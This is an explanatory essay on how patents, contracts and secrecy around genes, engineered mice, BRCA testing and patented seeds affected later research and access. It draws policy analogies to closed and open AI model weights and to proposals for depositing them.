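Older patents may also have made the effect of a patent look smaller than it was. Sampat and Williams counted 7,975 human genes with a patent of any date, so at least 3,117 of them were patented only through applications filed before the study period. If many of those genes were in the unsuccessful group, the researchers were partly comparing patented genes with other patented genes.

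### DuPont's mice

The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. One was the method behind Harvard's OncoMouse. The other, Cre-lox, uses an enzyme called Cre to cut DNA at marked places, which lets a scientist, for example, remove a gene from one organ when removing it everywhere would kill the animal.

According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), DuPont required academic researchers who used OncoMice or Cre-lox mice in the 1990s to obtain costly licences and report their progress every year. The company also wanted reach-through rights, which are claims on later discoveries made with the licensed tool. Scientists could usually get OncoMice but needed further licences for more applied work. Cre-lox mice were harder to obtain.

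The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, negotiated easier terms with DuPont for Cre-lox in 1998 and for OncoMice in 1999. Academics could get the animals by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee to cover the cost of supplying them. DuPont gave up royalties and reach-through rights on this research, and the non-profit Jackson Laboratory distributed the mice. BioCentury's *New model for academic licensing* suggested at the time that the Cre-lox agreement might set an example for other companies.

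*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the agreements to test what happens when access becomes easier. Scientists who create a new mouse usually publish an article about it, and others cite that article when they use the mouse. The study linked 2,171 mice to articles published between 1987 and 1998. About a tenth were Cre-lox or OncoMice. The rest were made with techniques the agreements did not cover, so their citation rates indicated how citations might have changed without the agreements.

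The method compares two changes. Suppose that citations to the affected mice rise from 10 to 13 a year, while citations to the other mice rise from 10 to 11. The estimated effect of the agreements is:

(13 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 2 extra citations a year.

Citations to the affected mice rose faster. Williams reports that an early version of the study put the difference at 20 to 40 per cent, close to her own estimate for Celera's genes. Most of the new citations came from scientists or institutions that had not cited the mouse before. The citing papers also used more keywords that nobody had linked to that mouse before, which suggests that scientists were trying new lines of work.

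The gains in citations differed between the two kinds of mice in a way that fits the old restrictions. Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to get, gained citations in journals of basic research. OncoMice gained them in applied journals, and scientists had previously needed extra licences to use these mice in applied research.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the final version of the study, also found that easier access did not reduce the number of new engineered mice. This is some evidence against the fear that weaker rights discourage invention. But the scientists who made new mice generally did not collect DuPont's licence fees, so the finding is weak evidence of whether a company would still pay to develop a new tool like Cre-lox.

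Citations are also only a rough measure of useful research. The agreements changed the price, the legal terms and the supply of animals at about the same time, so the study cannot show which change mattered most.

### Why the results differ

Sampat and Williams think disclosure may explain why Celera's contract slowed research but gene patents did not. A company that applied for a gene patent had to list the exact sequence, which then appeared in databases such as GenBank. Any scientist could study it there, whether or not the patent office granted the patent. Celera's customers had to accept its terms before they could see the data.

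| | Celera's data | Gene patents | DuPont's mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gave the owner control | A contract and the only copy | A patent | Patents and strict licences |
| What researchers could get without the owner's consent | Nothing, until the public project sequenced the gene | The full sequence | Published descriptions, but often not the animals |
| What the study compared | Celera's terms with free public data | Granted patents with refused ones | Strict terms with easy ones |
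| Effect on later research | 20 to 30 per cent less | None of importance on average | More citations, newcomers and new topics once terms eased |

Disclosure cannot be the whole explanation, because DuPont's patents were public too. A published gene sequence is often enough for a laboratory to make or find the DNA it needs, but recreating a mouse strain from its description takes much more work. DuPont also set conditions on academic research, while most holders of gene patents seem to have left academics alone. With both Celera and DuPont, scientists needed the company's cooperation to start work.

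The type of legal right therefore matters mainly because it affects who can get access to a discovery and on what terms. Either a patent or a contract can slow research if the owner controls something that scientists cannot easily replace. This explanation fits all three studies, though none tested it directly by placing similar discoveries under different kinds of right.

Sampat and Williams point out that an inventor who cannot get a patent may keep the discovery secret instead of giving it away, which complicates the case for refusing patents. They suggest that both Celera and the public might have been better off if the patent office had granted Celera's applications. This is uncertain, because a patent could have lasted 20 years and Celera's control lasted about two.

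### What this suggests for model weights

Celera gave its customers the gene sequences, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers only the model's answers. Judging by the evidence from Celera's genes and DuPont's mice, this tighter control should reduce research that needs the weights, such as studying how a model works internally or retraining it for a new purpose. It should also discourage newcomers with untested ideas, who have the least reason to pay for access or negotiate special terms.

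The comparison between genes and models is weakest on substitutes. Scientists studying a particular gene cannot answer the same question with a different one, but those who cannot get one model's weights may be able to use an open-weight model instead. Secrecy might therefore shift research between models without reducing the total. Results from the open-weight model may not apply to the closed one, though, which is a serious loss if most people use the closed one.

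Closed models can also make some research easier. A laboratory without the hardware to run a large model can pay a developer for each request, an option that had no equivalent for the mice. A scientist who only needs to classify thousands of documents may prefer to pay per request even when open weights are available.

The Human Genome Project ended Celera's secrecy, but no one is bound to end a model developer's. Although rivals may release models of similar ability, no public body has promised to reproduce a given model's weights within two years. The harm could therefore last longer than it did for Celera's genes. However, many models are obsolete after two years, and some might never have existed if their developers had been required to share them.

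Gene patents had a weak effect on later research, but patents may have a stronger effect in computing. The economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that after US courts struck down patents, later inventors cited them more often in computing and electronics, but not in drugs. If developers came to rely on patents instead of secrecy, patents might slow research on models more than they slowed research on genes.

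There is still little direct evidence on models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 AI models, using a language model to classify whether the scientists had only mentioned the model, used it or customised it. Since 2019, 78 per cent of the models that scientists used or customised were open-weight. Scientists customised the open-weight models in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for closed models.

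The 78 per cent figure does not show that scientists prefer open models, because most of the models they could choose from were open. Of all the models in the study, 48 per cent were open-weight and 8.6 per cent were closed but available. The rest were unreleased or lacked clear documentation. Open-weight models therefore made up about 85 per cent of those known to be available:

48 ÷ (48 + 8.6) ≈ 0.85.

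The gap in customisation is more informative, and it fits the prediction that secrecy limits attempts to adapt a model. But the open and closed models differed in other ways. Vision models accounted for 62 per cent of all use, while much of the growth in closed models came from very large language models. A scientist may need to retrain a small vision model to recognise a particular kind of cell, but can often give a large language model written instructions instead of retraining it.

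Cost and habit also affect which models scientists use. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average model in scientific use, and scientists in every field tended to choose models at least three years old. Releasing the weights of the largest models would not by itself give every laboratory the means to run them.

Use of closed models grew by 423 per cent a year between 2020 and 2023, and use of open models by 24 per cent. At those rates, closed use grew about 143-fold in three years, from a very low level, and open use roughly doubled. Secrecy evidently does not deter scientists who only need a model's outputs.

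Restricting access to a model may make research on it less reliable. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that many experiments with language models rest on assumptions that scientists can check only for open-weight models. For example, a high score on a test means little if the answers were in the training data. Counting papers would miss this harm, because scientists can publish studies of closed models without being able to rule out such problems.

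A better test would follow research on a model before and after its developer released the weights, much as Murray and colleagues did with DuPont's mice. It would need a comparison group of similar models that stayed closed, because interest in any model changes as it ages.

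## Who got access, and what did owners have to disclose?

Patent owners had to publish their inventions, but until the patents expired they could decide who used them. Stanford and the University of California licensed the basic method of gene splicing to any company that paid a modest fee. Myriad Genetics kept BRCA testing in the United States to itself and used its customers' samples to build a private database that outlasted its patents. Developers of closed models have more freedom than any of these owners, because they don't have to publish their models and can keep them secret indefinitely.

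### Gene splicing for anyone who paid

In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California and their colleagues published a method for splicing a gene into a plasmid and letting bacteria copy it. Most companies that wanted bacteria to produce a human protein, such as insulin, needed this method. The universities applied for a US patent in November 1974, about a week before the deadline set by their own publication. By then they could no longer get patents in most other countries, where an inventor has to apply before publishing. The first of three patents issued in December 1980, and all three expired in December 1997.

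Stanford handled the licensing for both universities. A company paid $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year, plus a royalty of between 0.5 and 1 per cent on finished products such as drugs. Academic scientists needed no licence. In all, 468 companies signed. Stanford OTL's *OTL overview*, a presentation by the university's licensing office, puts the income at $255 million. Licensees sold roughly $35 billion of products made with the method, so the universities received about:

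$255 million ÷ $35 billion ≈ 0.7 per cent of sales.

At that price, few companies had much reason to fight the patents in court. The universities sold no drugs, so each new licensee brought in money without competing with them.

The Cohen–Boyer licences show that a patent on a basic tool need not restrict its use. They are weaker evidence that the patents helped the method spread, because scientists could already read how to do it. They are also unusual, since only three of the university's 10,000 or so inventions became big earners, according to Stanford OTL.

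### One laboratory for a whole country

Myriad sold a BRCA test, so every other laboratory that offered one was a competitor. OncorMed, a company with its own BRCA1 patent, sued Myriad in 1997. Myriad countersued the day after its first BRCA1 patent issued, and it gained control of OncorMed's patent rights in the settlement. *After Myriad* (Cook-Deegan and Niehaus, 2014) counts nine laboratories that stopped offering BRCA tests in the United States. Through 2013, Myriad performed more than a million tests and took in over $2.8 billion. That was about 11 times what the gene-splicing patents earned, but Myriad's revenue also had to cover the cost of running the tests.

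It is hard to show that the patents raised the price of BRCA tests before 2013. *Impact of gene patents and licensing practices on access to genetic testing* (Cook-Deegan, DeRienzo and colleagues, 2010) compared BRCA tests with tests for inherited colon cancer. Owners had patented the colon cancer genes too, but they licensed them to several laboratories. Because the tests differ in size, the study compared the price per DNA segment that the laboratory had to copy and read. Myriad charged $3,120 for BRCA, or about $38 a segment. For two colon cancer tests, where it had competitors, it charged about $41 and $49 a segment. Non-profit laboratories charged between $29 and $77 a segment for their colon cancer tests.

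One weakness of the comparison is that other laboratories may have based their prices on Myriad's, since Myriad was among the first to sell a test of this kind. The price of Myriad's test also rose from $2,400 at launch to about $4,100 by 2013, while the cost of sequencing DNA fell sharply.

The harm to patients is clearer when they need to check a result. A woman who tests positive may decide to have her breasts or ovaries removed, and one of the plaintiffs against Myriad had to decide without the second test she wanted. SACGHS's *Gene Patents and Licensing Practices and Their Impact on Patient Access* (2010), a US government advisory committee report, concluded that patients cannot get an independent second test when one company enforces its patents against all the others. Laboratories also cannot exchange samples to check one another's accuracy.

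A sole provider's mistakes can therefore last longer. In 2006 researchers reported that Myriad's standard test missed some large deletions and duplications in the BRCA genes. The geneticist Wendy Chung told Congress that competition would have prevented the delay in fixing it. Myriad replied that it had tested for the five most common of these changes since 2002 and was already developing a fuller test, which it launched in 2006.

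Some patients could not use the test because Myriad did not accept their insurance. Two of the plaintiffs had Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, in states where Myriad did not take it. But a sole provider has a strong reason to persuade insurers to pay. By 2008 Myriad had contracts with more than 300 insurers, and it reported that fewer than 5 per cent of its patients paid for the test themselves.

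Patents and licences also limited access to genetic tests other than BRCA. In a survey of American laboratory directors that SACGHS cites, 25 per cent had stopped offering a genetic test because of a patent or licence, and 53 per cent had decided not to develop one.

Hereditary haemochromatosis is a disease in which the body absorbs too much iron. The history of the test for it suggests that licensing policy affects access more than the patent does. When one company held exclusive rights, about 30 per cent of laboratories in a 2002 survey had dropped the test or never offered it. A later owner of the same patents licensed them widely, and by 2008 researchers found little remaining controversy.

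### What happened after June 2013

The Supreme Court ruled against Myriad's claims on isolated genes shortly after 10:30 a.m. on June 13, 2013. By noon, two companies had said they would sell BRCA tests. One, Gene by Gene, offered its test for $995, according to the biotechnology news magazine GEN (2013). Cook-Deegan and Niehaus collected laboratories' list prices over the following year for a full test of both BRCA genes, including large deletions and duplications.

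| Laboratory | List price |
|---|---|
| Myriad | $4,040 |
| LabCorp | $2,895 |
| Quest Diagnostics | $2,495 |
| Ambry, GeneDx and the University of Washington | $2,200 |
| Invitae | $1,500 |
| Counsyl | $999 |

Myriad's rivals charged 28 to 75 per cent less than Myriad. Invitae's price also covered panels of up to 29 genes. By May 2022, 43 companies were selling 211 panels for inherited breast and related cancers.

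After the Supreme Court's ruling, Myriad sued at least seven companies over patent claims the Court had not considered. One defendant, Gene by Gene, agreed to leave the US market. But a judge refused to make another, Ambry, stop testing while its case continued, and by February 2015 the remaining cases had ended in settlement or dismissal.

Other changes besides the ruling also helped lower prices. Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sorry you asked?* that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 10,000-fold between 2006 and 2015, and that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, changed how it paid for genetic tests in 2013. The medical director of one laboratory told them it would have tested many genes at once even without the ruling.

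Timing is the best evidence that the patents mattered. Before June 2013, competitors sold panels of cancer genes that left out BRCA1 and BRCA2. They began adding the two genes within two hours of the Court's ruling, a change too sudden to be explained by gradually falling costs.

The speed of that change also shows the patent system working as intended. Rivals could start so quickly partly because the sequences of both genes had been public for years.

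### When words cannot describe the invention

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right in return for a published description that a skilled person can follow. This works well for a machine that an engineer can build from drawings, but it worked less well for living things. If a company found a useful mould in a handful of soil, another scientist might follow the company's directions exactly and never find the same mould.

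Courts and governments solved this by accepting the organism as part of the description. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), a US appeals court allowed the inventors of an antibiotic to complete their description by depositing the microbe that produced it with a government collection in Peoria, Illinois. Chakrabarty deposited his oil-degrading bacteria in the same collection.

Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit at a recognised collection counts in every member country. Without the treaty, inventors who wanted patents in several countries might have had to make a deposit in each. The collection must keep the sample for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it. A sample deposited when the inventor applies should therefore outlast a 20-year patent by at least ten years.

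National law decides who may have a sample and when. In the United States, the inventor can restrict access until the patent issues but must then lift the restrictions. In Europe, samples generally become available when the patent office publishes the application, though the applicant can limit access to an independent expert until the office grants the patent. If the application fails, that limit can last for 20 years from filing.

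Inventors could accept these terms because a patent binds even people who have the sample. A rival could obtain a living copy of the invention and still not be allowed to sell it.

A deposit describes only one organism, which became a problem as companies began to claim whole classes of molecules by what they did. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered patents on antibodies, which are proteins that attach to a particular target. The target here was PCSK9, a protein that makes it harder for the body to remove LDL cholesterol. Amgen and Sanofi had each developed an antibody drug that blocked PCSK9. In 2014 Amgen obtained patents on every antibody that attached to certain parts of PCSK9 and blocked it, and sued Sanofi.

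Amgen listed the amino acid sequences of 26 such antibodies. Venable's *Supreme Court Affirms Lack of Enablement in Amgen v. Sanofi Antibody Patent* (2023) explains that Amgen also gave two methods for finding others. One was to produce a wide range of antibodies and test each one. The other was to take an antibody that worked, replace some of its amino acids with similar ones, and test the results.

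The second method sounds simple, but the number of candidates grows very quickly. Suppose that 60 amino acids in an antibody affect how it attaches, and that each has two close substitutes. There are 34,220 ways to choose three of the 60, and 2³ = 8 ways to replace the chosen three:

34,220 × 8 = 273,760 candidates from one antibody.

Scientists cannot reliably predict which of these will work, so they have to test them. A unanimous Court held the patents invalid, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in its opinion that Amgen's methods were "little more than two research assignments", BioWorld reported.

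Fraser, writing on SCOTUSblog, identifies the Court's central rule as "The more one claims, the more one must enable." An inventor may leave some experiments to the reader, but only as many as are reasonable for that kind of invention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen could still patent the particular antibodies it had found. A patent that narrow may be worth little, because a rival can try to avoid it by changing a few amino acids. The Court accepted this result because a broader patent would have let Amgen stop companies from selling antibodies Amgen had never made.

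### Myriad's database

Myriad's patents disclosed the normal sequences of the two genes, but a laboratory also has to know which variants are harmless and which greatly raise the risk of cancer. For a rare variant, the only way to tell may be to collect test results and family histories from many people who carry it.

Myriad's patents gave it an enormous advantage in collecting data because they meant that almost every American sample went to its laboratory. Until 2004 it shared much of this data, contributing roughly 80 per cent of the entries in a public database of breast cancer variants. It then stopped sharing most new data. Doctors who used its online system had to agree not to pass the information on without permission.

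Myriad used its private data as a selling point. *Our Shared Code* reports that, according to Myriad, only 3 per cent of its tests ended with a variant it could not interpret, compared with about 20 per cent at most European laboratories. The article also quotes Robert Cook-Deegan's warning that "databases and trade secrets don't expire like patents do". Myriad's broadest BRCA patents were due to expire by the end of 2015, but no law required it to release the data then.

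The 2013 ruling gave Myriad's new competitors a reason to pool their results, since none could catch up alone. Many sent variants to ClinVar, a public database that the US government had recently set up for all human genes. Doctors and patients added reports that Myriad had sent them. An international group built BRCA Exchange, a free website that combines data from laboratories around the world. The site listed 11,923 variants at its first release in October 2016, fewer than Myriad had, and 72,467 by March 2024.

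Some of Myriad's rivals shared their data less freely. *BRCA Challenge*, the paper that introduced BRCA Exchange, compares it with BRCA Share, which holds variants from two of those rivals, Quest and LabCorp. Academics can use BRCA Share for free, but companies have to pay.

Myriad argued that public data were not reliable enough for patients. In GenomeWeb's *Genomic Variant Data Sharing Gains Support* (2018), Myriad's chief medical officer cited a study in which laboratories disagreed on classifications about 17 per cent of the time. That was a fair warning against copying a classification without checking it. But scientists could measure the disagreement only because the laboratories had published their conclusions, and they couldn't check Myriad's in the same way.

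Even Myriad's own patients had trouble getting their data. The ACLU's *HIPAA Complaint* (2016) describes four patients who asked for all the variants the company had found in their samples. Myriad at first refused to give them more than their test reports. It has since shared at least a little data. ClinVar Miner's *List of variants reported as benign for breast-ovarian cancer* includes 12 BRCA1 variants that Myriad submitted.

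Myriad disclosed what it had patented, as required, and then used the patents to gather more valuable information about genetic variants, which it did not have to disclose. Competitors and public researchers needed years to rebuild part of that information, and they could do so only because people still carried the same variants and other laboratories could test them.

### Permission to do research

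A research exemption lets scientists use a patented invention without the owner's consent. The American exemption is so narrow that it hardly helps them. John Madey, a physicist who had run a laser laboratory at Duke University, personally owned patents on some of the lab's equipment. He left after a dispute and sued when Duke kept using the equipment. Duke argued that the exemption applied because it was a university doing research.

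In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited the experimental use exemption to work done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". UNCTAD's *Madey v. Duke University, 307 F.3d 1351 (Fed. Cir. 2002)* explains that the exemption does not cover work that furthers an institution's legitimate business, even if nobody makes a profit. Because a university's business includes teaching and research, almost none of its laboratory work would qualify. Cai's *Madey v. Duke University* concludes that the ruling practically ended the exemption for academic research.

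Most European countries allow experiments on the subject of a patent. A scientist may test whether a patented gene causes a disease, or try to improve a patented method. The exemption usually doesn't cover using a patented tool to study something else, although Belgium's law is broader. It also doesn't generally let a hospital sell a patented test. Myriad never achieved a testing monopoly in Europe, but Cook-Deegan and colleagues (2010) attribute this to narrower patents, resistance from public health services and the difficulty of enforcing patents there.

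The boundary between research and medical care was disputed in the United States too. The University of Pennsylvania's laboratory had limited its BRCA testing to patients in research projects funded by the National Cancer Institute, but Myriad objected because the laboratory charged other institutions for the work. In 1999 the company and the institute agreed on what counted as research. Scientists could test without a licence for their own grant-funded research if the grant, rather than the patient or an insurer, paid. The institute's projects could also buy tests from Myriad at a large discount, and Myriad gave up any claim to the discoveries, much as DuPont did that year for cancer-prone mice.

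SACGHS recommended that Congress exempt research and patient testing from liability for infringing gene patents. Three members dissented, and Congress did not act. An exemption would have protected laboratories that already had the materials and data they needed, but it would not have required DuPont to supply mice or Myriad to open its database.

### A model that nobody else can run

Using a closed model is more like sending a blood sample to Myriad than like taking a Cohen–Boyer licence. Cohen–Boyer licensees carried out the gene-splicing method in their own laboratories and could continue for free after 1997. A closed model's customers may pay a low, published price, as many Cohen–Boyer licensees did, but they never get the means to run the model themselves.

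The developer also learns from its customers' requests, if its terms allow it to use them. A company with far more users than its rivals could gather evidence of its model's failures that nobody else has. For now, this advantage is weaker than Myriad's was, because customers can choose among several developers and no patent forces them all to use one.

Regulators can require developers to disclose some information despite trade secrecy. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but not to publish the weights.

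A model's owner can also withdraw access to it. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, a model for writing computer code, that it would shut off access three days later. Scientists whose studies relied on Codex objected, and the company kept it available to researchers for a while. If a developer deletes a closed model, nobody can repeat an experiment on it, whereas a BRCA patient can now ask another laboratory to test the same genes.

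A research exemption would do little about this. It could protect a scientist who already has a copy of the weights, but most scientists who want to study a closed model don't have one.

### Would a deposit of weights help?

Lawmakers could offer developers a stronger right in their weights in return for disclosure or for depositing a copy with a trusted body. Such a deposit would resemble the deposit of microbes under the Budapest Treaty. It suits models better in one respect, because a stored microbe can mutate or die, while an exact copy of the weights will stay the same as long as someone maintains the file and the software that runs it.

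But nobody can learn how to make the model from its weights alone. They would also need the training data and methods, which the developer could keep secret after depositing the weights. The developer would then be in much the same position as Myriad, with a legal right over one part of its work and the rest kept secret. If lawmakers want the public to learn something in return for the right, they would have to specify what the developer must disclose. Under the reasoning in *Amgen*, depositing one set of weights would justify a right over that model and perhaps close copies, but not over every model that can do the same job.

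The length of the right matters just as much. Suppose the value of using a model halves every year. The share of its total value that remains after 20 years is:

0.5²⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,048,576, or about one millionth.

If a model lost half its value each year, the public would get almost nothing from a release after 20 years. After three years, 12.5 per cent of the value would remain, so the owner would have kept most of it and others would still get something useful. If value fell by only a fifth each year, about 51 per cent would remain after three years and about 1 per cent after 20. The right term depends on how quickly models lose their value, but 20 years is far too long under either assumption. Celera's customers paid millions for about two years of early access to gene sequences, which suggests that a short period of control can be very valuable.

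Theft is a more serious objection. A thief has little reason to break into a collection of patented microbes, because anyone can usually request a sample. Weights would have to stay secret until the release date, and a body that held them for every major developer would be an attractive target. Even if its chance of a successful break-in were only 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be:

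1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or about 10 per cent.

One break-in could expose every model in the collection. The developer could reduce the risk by encrypting the file and giving the key to a different body, so that a thief would have to break into both. Before the file was encrypted, someone would have to run the model to confirm that it was genuine, because otherwise a developer could deposit something useless. Alternatively, the body could store only a digital fingerprint of the weights. This would later prove which file the developer had used, but it would not preserve the model if the developer deleted it.

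Developers might not want this bargain. Those with good security can already keep their models secret indefinitely, so a right that ended after three years would have to offer them something more, such as protection against people who innocently obtained a leaked copy. The bargain might appeal most to developers that already release their weights, since they have given up secrecy and rely only on a licence. If it were voluntary, developers of the models that outsiders find hardest to study would probably decline it.

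A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Business customers sometimes require a software supplier to leave its source code with a third party, which hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A law could similarly require a developer that retires a widely used model to preserve the weights and let approved researchers run them on secure computers. Old weights are usually less valuable to a thief, and the developer would lose little by sharing a product it no longer sells. Researchers could then repeat earlier experiments, but they still couldn't use the weights of the newest models.

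## Who owns the offspring of a patented seed, and of a released model?

A farmer who grows a patented seed can sell the crop, but the patent holder can stop him from replanting it. Courts in the United States and Canada reached this result through patent law, against farmers who had signed no contract covering the seed in dispute. Plant breeders also have a milder right, which lets anyone breed from a protected variety but sometimes requires the first breeder's consent to sell the result. Developers of open-weight models mostly lack both kinds of right, so their control over models built on their weights depends largely on licence terms.

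### Bowman's soybeans

Monsanto engineered soybeans to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller in its product Roundup. Farmers who bought the seed agreed to plant it for one season only. They could sell the harvest for food or animal feed but could not save any for planting.

Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, kept to this agreement for his main crop each year. He thought his late-season crop was too risky to justify the price of Monsanto's seed, so for that he bought soybeans meant for eating from a grain elevator, a business that buys and resells harvests. He expected many of them to carry the resistance gene because most local farmers grew Monsanto's soybeans. He planted them, sprayed the field, and saved seed from the surviving plants for the next year. He harvested eight crops this way before Monsanto sued, and a trial court awarded the company $84,456.

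Bowman relied on exhaustion, the rule that an authorised sale ends the patent holder's control over the use and resale of the item sold. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence, as ABA Journal reported in *SCOTUS rejects farmer's 'blame the bean' defense and patent exhaustion claim*. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), which WIPO reproduces, limits exhaustion to the particular beans that Bowman bought. He could eat them, resell them or feed them to animals, but he could not make new patented beans by planting them.

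Kagan was worried about how fast seeds multiply. One plant can produce dozens of beans. If each bean yields 24 and a farmer replants them all, one bean becomes this many after eight crops:

24⁸ ≈ 110 billion.

If exhaustion covered the copies, Monsanto's patent would in effect last for one sale instead of 20 years. Unlike a plant variety certificate, a patent lets its owner stop farmers from saving seed. The Court noted this difference in its 2001 ruling on patented corn, and Bowman's reading would have erased it.

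Bowman argued that seeds are meant to be planted, so planting them is ordinary use. Kagan answered that ordinary buyers have Monsanto's permission to grow one crop, and that a farmer who bought seed without an express licence could reasonably claim an implied one. Bowman also argued that the beans had copied themselves. Kagan called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and noted that Bowman had chosen the beans, killed the plants without the gene, and decided when to sow seed from the survivors.

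The Court limited its ruling to Bowman's situation and left open cases where an item copies itself outside the buyer's control, or where copying is a necessary but incidental step in using it for something else. For comparison, Kagan cited a copyright rule that lets the owner of a copy of a program make the further copy needed to run it. A computer makes a similar copy of a model's weights each time it loads them from disk into memory, so *Bowman* would not settle whether a buyer could run a patented model.

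### Schmeiser's canola

Percy Schmeiser grew canola in Saskatchewan and had never bought Monsanto's Roundup-resistant seed or signed its licence. Five other growers in his area planted it in 1996. The next year, Schmeiser sprayed Roundup on about three acres near a road, and roughly 60 per cent of the plants survived. He harvested that patch and stored the seed separately over the winter. In March 1998 Monsanto warned him that it believed he was growing its canola without a licence. He planted the saved seed anyway, on about 1,030 acres, and tests found that 95 to 98 per cent of the crop was resistant.

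Nobody established how the first plants arrived. But the trial judge found that stray seed could not explain such a pure crop, and that Schmeiser knew or should have known what he was planting.

In *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the finding of infringement by five votes to four. Two years earlier, in the Harvard mouse case, the same court had refused to allow patents on higher life forms. Monsanto's patent claims covered the modified gene and the cells containing it, not the whole plant. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and Justice Morris Fish wrote that growing a plant made of patented cells still uses those cells. They compared this to building a structure from patented Lego blocks, which would use the blocks even if nobody had patented the structure.

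Schmeiser argued that he had not used the gene's resistance to Roundup because he had not sprayed the 1998 crop with it. The majority replied that the gene was useful in reserve, like a fire extinguisher, because he could have sprayed if weeds had become a problem. He also compared himself to a farmer who owns the calves sired by a stray bull. The judges answered that owning the plants would not be a defence to patent infringement.

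A business that possesses a patented thing is presumed to use it, but an innocent farmer can rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the plants were unwelcome and that he quickly arranged to have them removed.

Justice Louise Arbour, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the patent was valid but thought it covered genes and cells only in the laboratory, before they grew into a plant. In her view, a broader reading would indirectly give Monsanto the control over plants that the court had just refused Harvard over mice. She noted that Monsanto could still use contracts to forbid its customers from saving seed. Her reading fits the mouse decision better, but a contract would not have helped against Schmeiser, who was not a customer.

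Schmeiser nevertheless paid Monsanto nothing. The company could have asked for damages, which measure the patent holder's loss, but chose to claim the profit he had made from the invention. The trial judge had set this at $19,832. The Supreme Court compared his profit with what he would have earned from the best alternative that did not infringe, which was ordinary canola. He had sold the crop as animal feed at no premium, and no court had found that he sprayed it to control weeds, so the difference was zero. Damages might have been a better choice for Monsanto, because a licence for his fields would have cost:

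1,030 acres × $15 = $15,450.

The American court held that Bowman had made new copies of the invention. The Canadian judges doubted that Schmeiser had "made" the gene or the cells and relied on his use of them instead. Exhaustion did not come up in Canada, because Schmeiser did not claim to have bought the seed. Both rulings depended on a patent, which binds people who have never dealt with its owner.

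### The breeders' compromise

Plant breeders need one another's varieties because almost every new variety descends from an existing one. UPOV's treaty on breeders' rights has therefore always let anyone use a protected variety to breed another. Until 1991, breeders could usually sell the new variety without the original breeder's consent.

This was unfair to some of the breeders who had done most of the work. Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek (2020), in *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?*, explain that a grower could find a mutant of a protected flower, perhaps with a new petal colour, and register it as a separate variety. The original breeder, who might have spent up to 20 years on crossing and selection, would receive nothing. Breeders also feared that biotechnology companies would add one gene to a successful variety and take over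 its market.

The 1991 version of the treaty introduced the essentially derived variety. A variety falls into this category if:

- it comes predominantly from one initial variety;
- it is clearly distinguishable from that variety;
- it otherwise keeps the initial variety's essential characteristics, apart from differences caused by the act of derivation.

Anyone may still create such a variety and obtain rights in it, but selling it requires the first breeder's consent as long as the initial variety is protected.

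The treaty also prevents long chains of permissions, because a breeder gets rights over essentially derived varieties only if the breeder's own variety is not itself essentially derived. Suppose Ana breeds a rose, Ben derives a second from it, and Carla derives a third from Ben's. If all three roses are protected and both later ones are essentially derived from Ana's, a nursery that wants to sell Carla's rose needs permission from Ana and Carla, but not from Ben. UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023) confirm that the same holds however many derived varieties lie between the first and the last.

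### How breeders measure descent

According to the 2023 notes, which do not bind national courts, a derived variety should keep "almost the whole genome" of the initial one. A mutant or an edited plant with a single parent meets this test automatically. A plant with two parents can also meet it if a breeder repeatedly crosses the offspring back to the same variety. Each cross halves the other parent's expected share of the genome, so after the first cross and five backcrosses the initial variety's average share is:

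1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98.4 per cent.

Breeders test for descent by comparing genetic markers, which are identifiable points in the DNA. One measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of markers that both plants have by the number that at least one has. If two lettuces have 100 different markers between them and share 96, their score is 0.96. A UPOV paper lists thresholds of 0.96 for lettuce and 0.6 for ryegrass, which differ because the normal variation within a species differs between crops.

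The thresholds are also hard to compare because laboratories use different formulas. Oilseed rape has a threshold of 0.85 on the Dice index, which counts shared markers twice. The same result on the Jaccard index would be:

0.85 ÷ (2 − 0.85) ≈ 0.74.

A similarity score above the threshold shifts the burden of proof to the second breeder, who has to show how the plant was bred. The score does not prove derivation, because two varieties from the same cross can be very similar although neither descends from the other. Euroseeds (2024), which represents the European seed industry, supports shifting the burden this way. A presentation on UPOV's website describes similarity thresholds as a useful tool, but "not the definitive determinant".

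Breeders disagree more about how much a derived plant may differ from the original. The Australian authorities adopted a narrow reading, under which a variety that changes an essential characteristic is no longer essentially derived. Krieger and colleagues object that colour is often a flower's most important feature, so this reading would exclude the colour mutants that the rule was meant to cover. Krieger works for an association of breeders who would benefit from a broader rule, but the argument is sound. The 2023 notes moved towards the broader rule by setting no limit on the number of differences and allowing them to include essential characteristics. The Dutch plant variety board (Raad voor plantenrassen) says in *New version Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* that the change increases the first breeder's protection.

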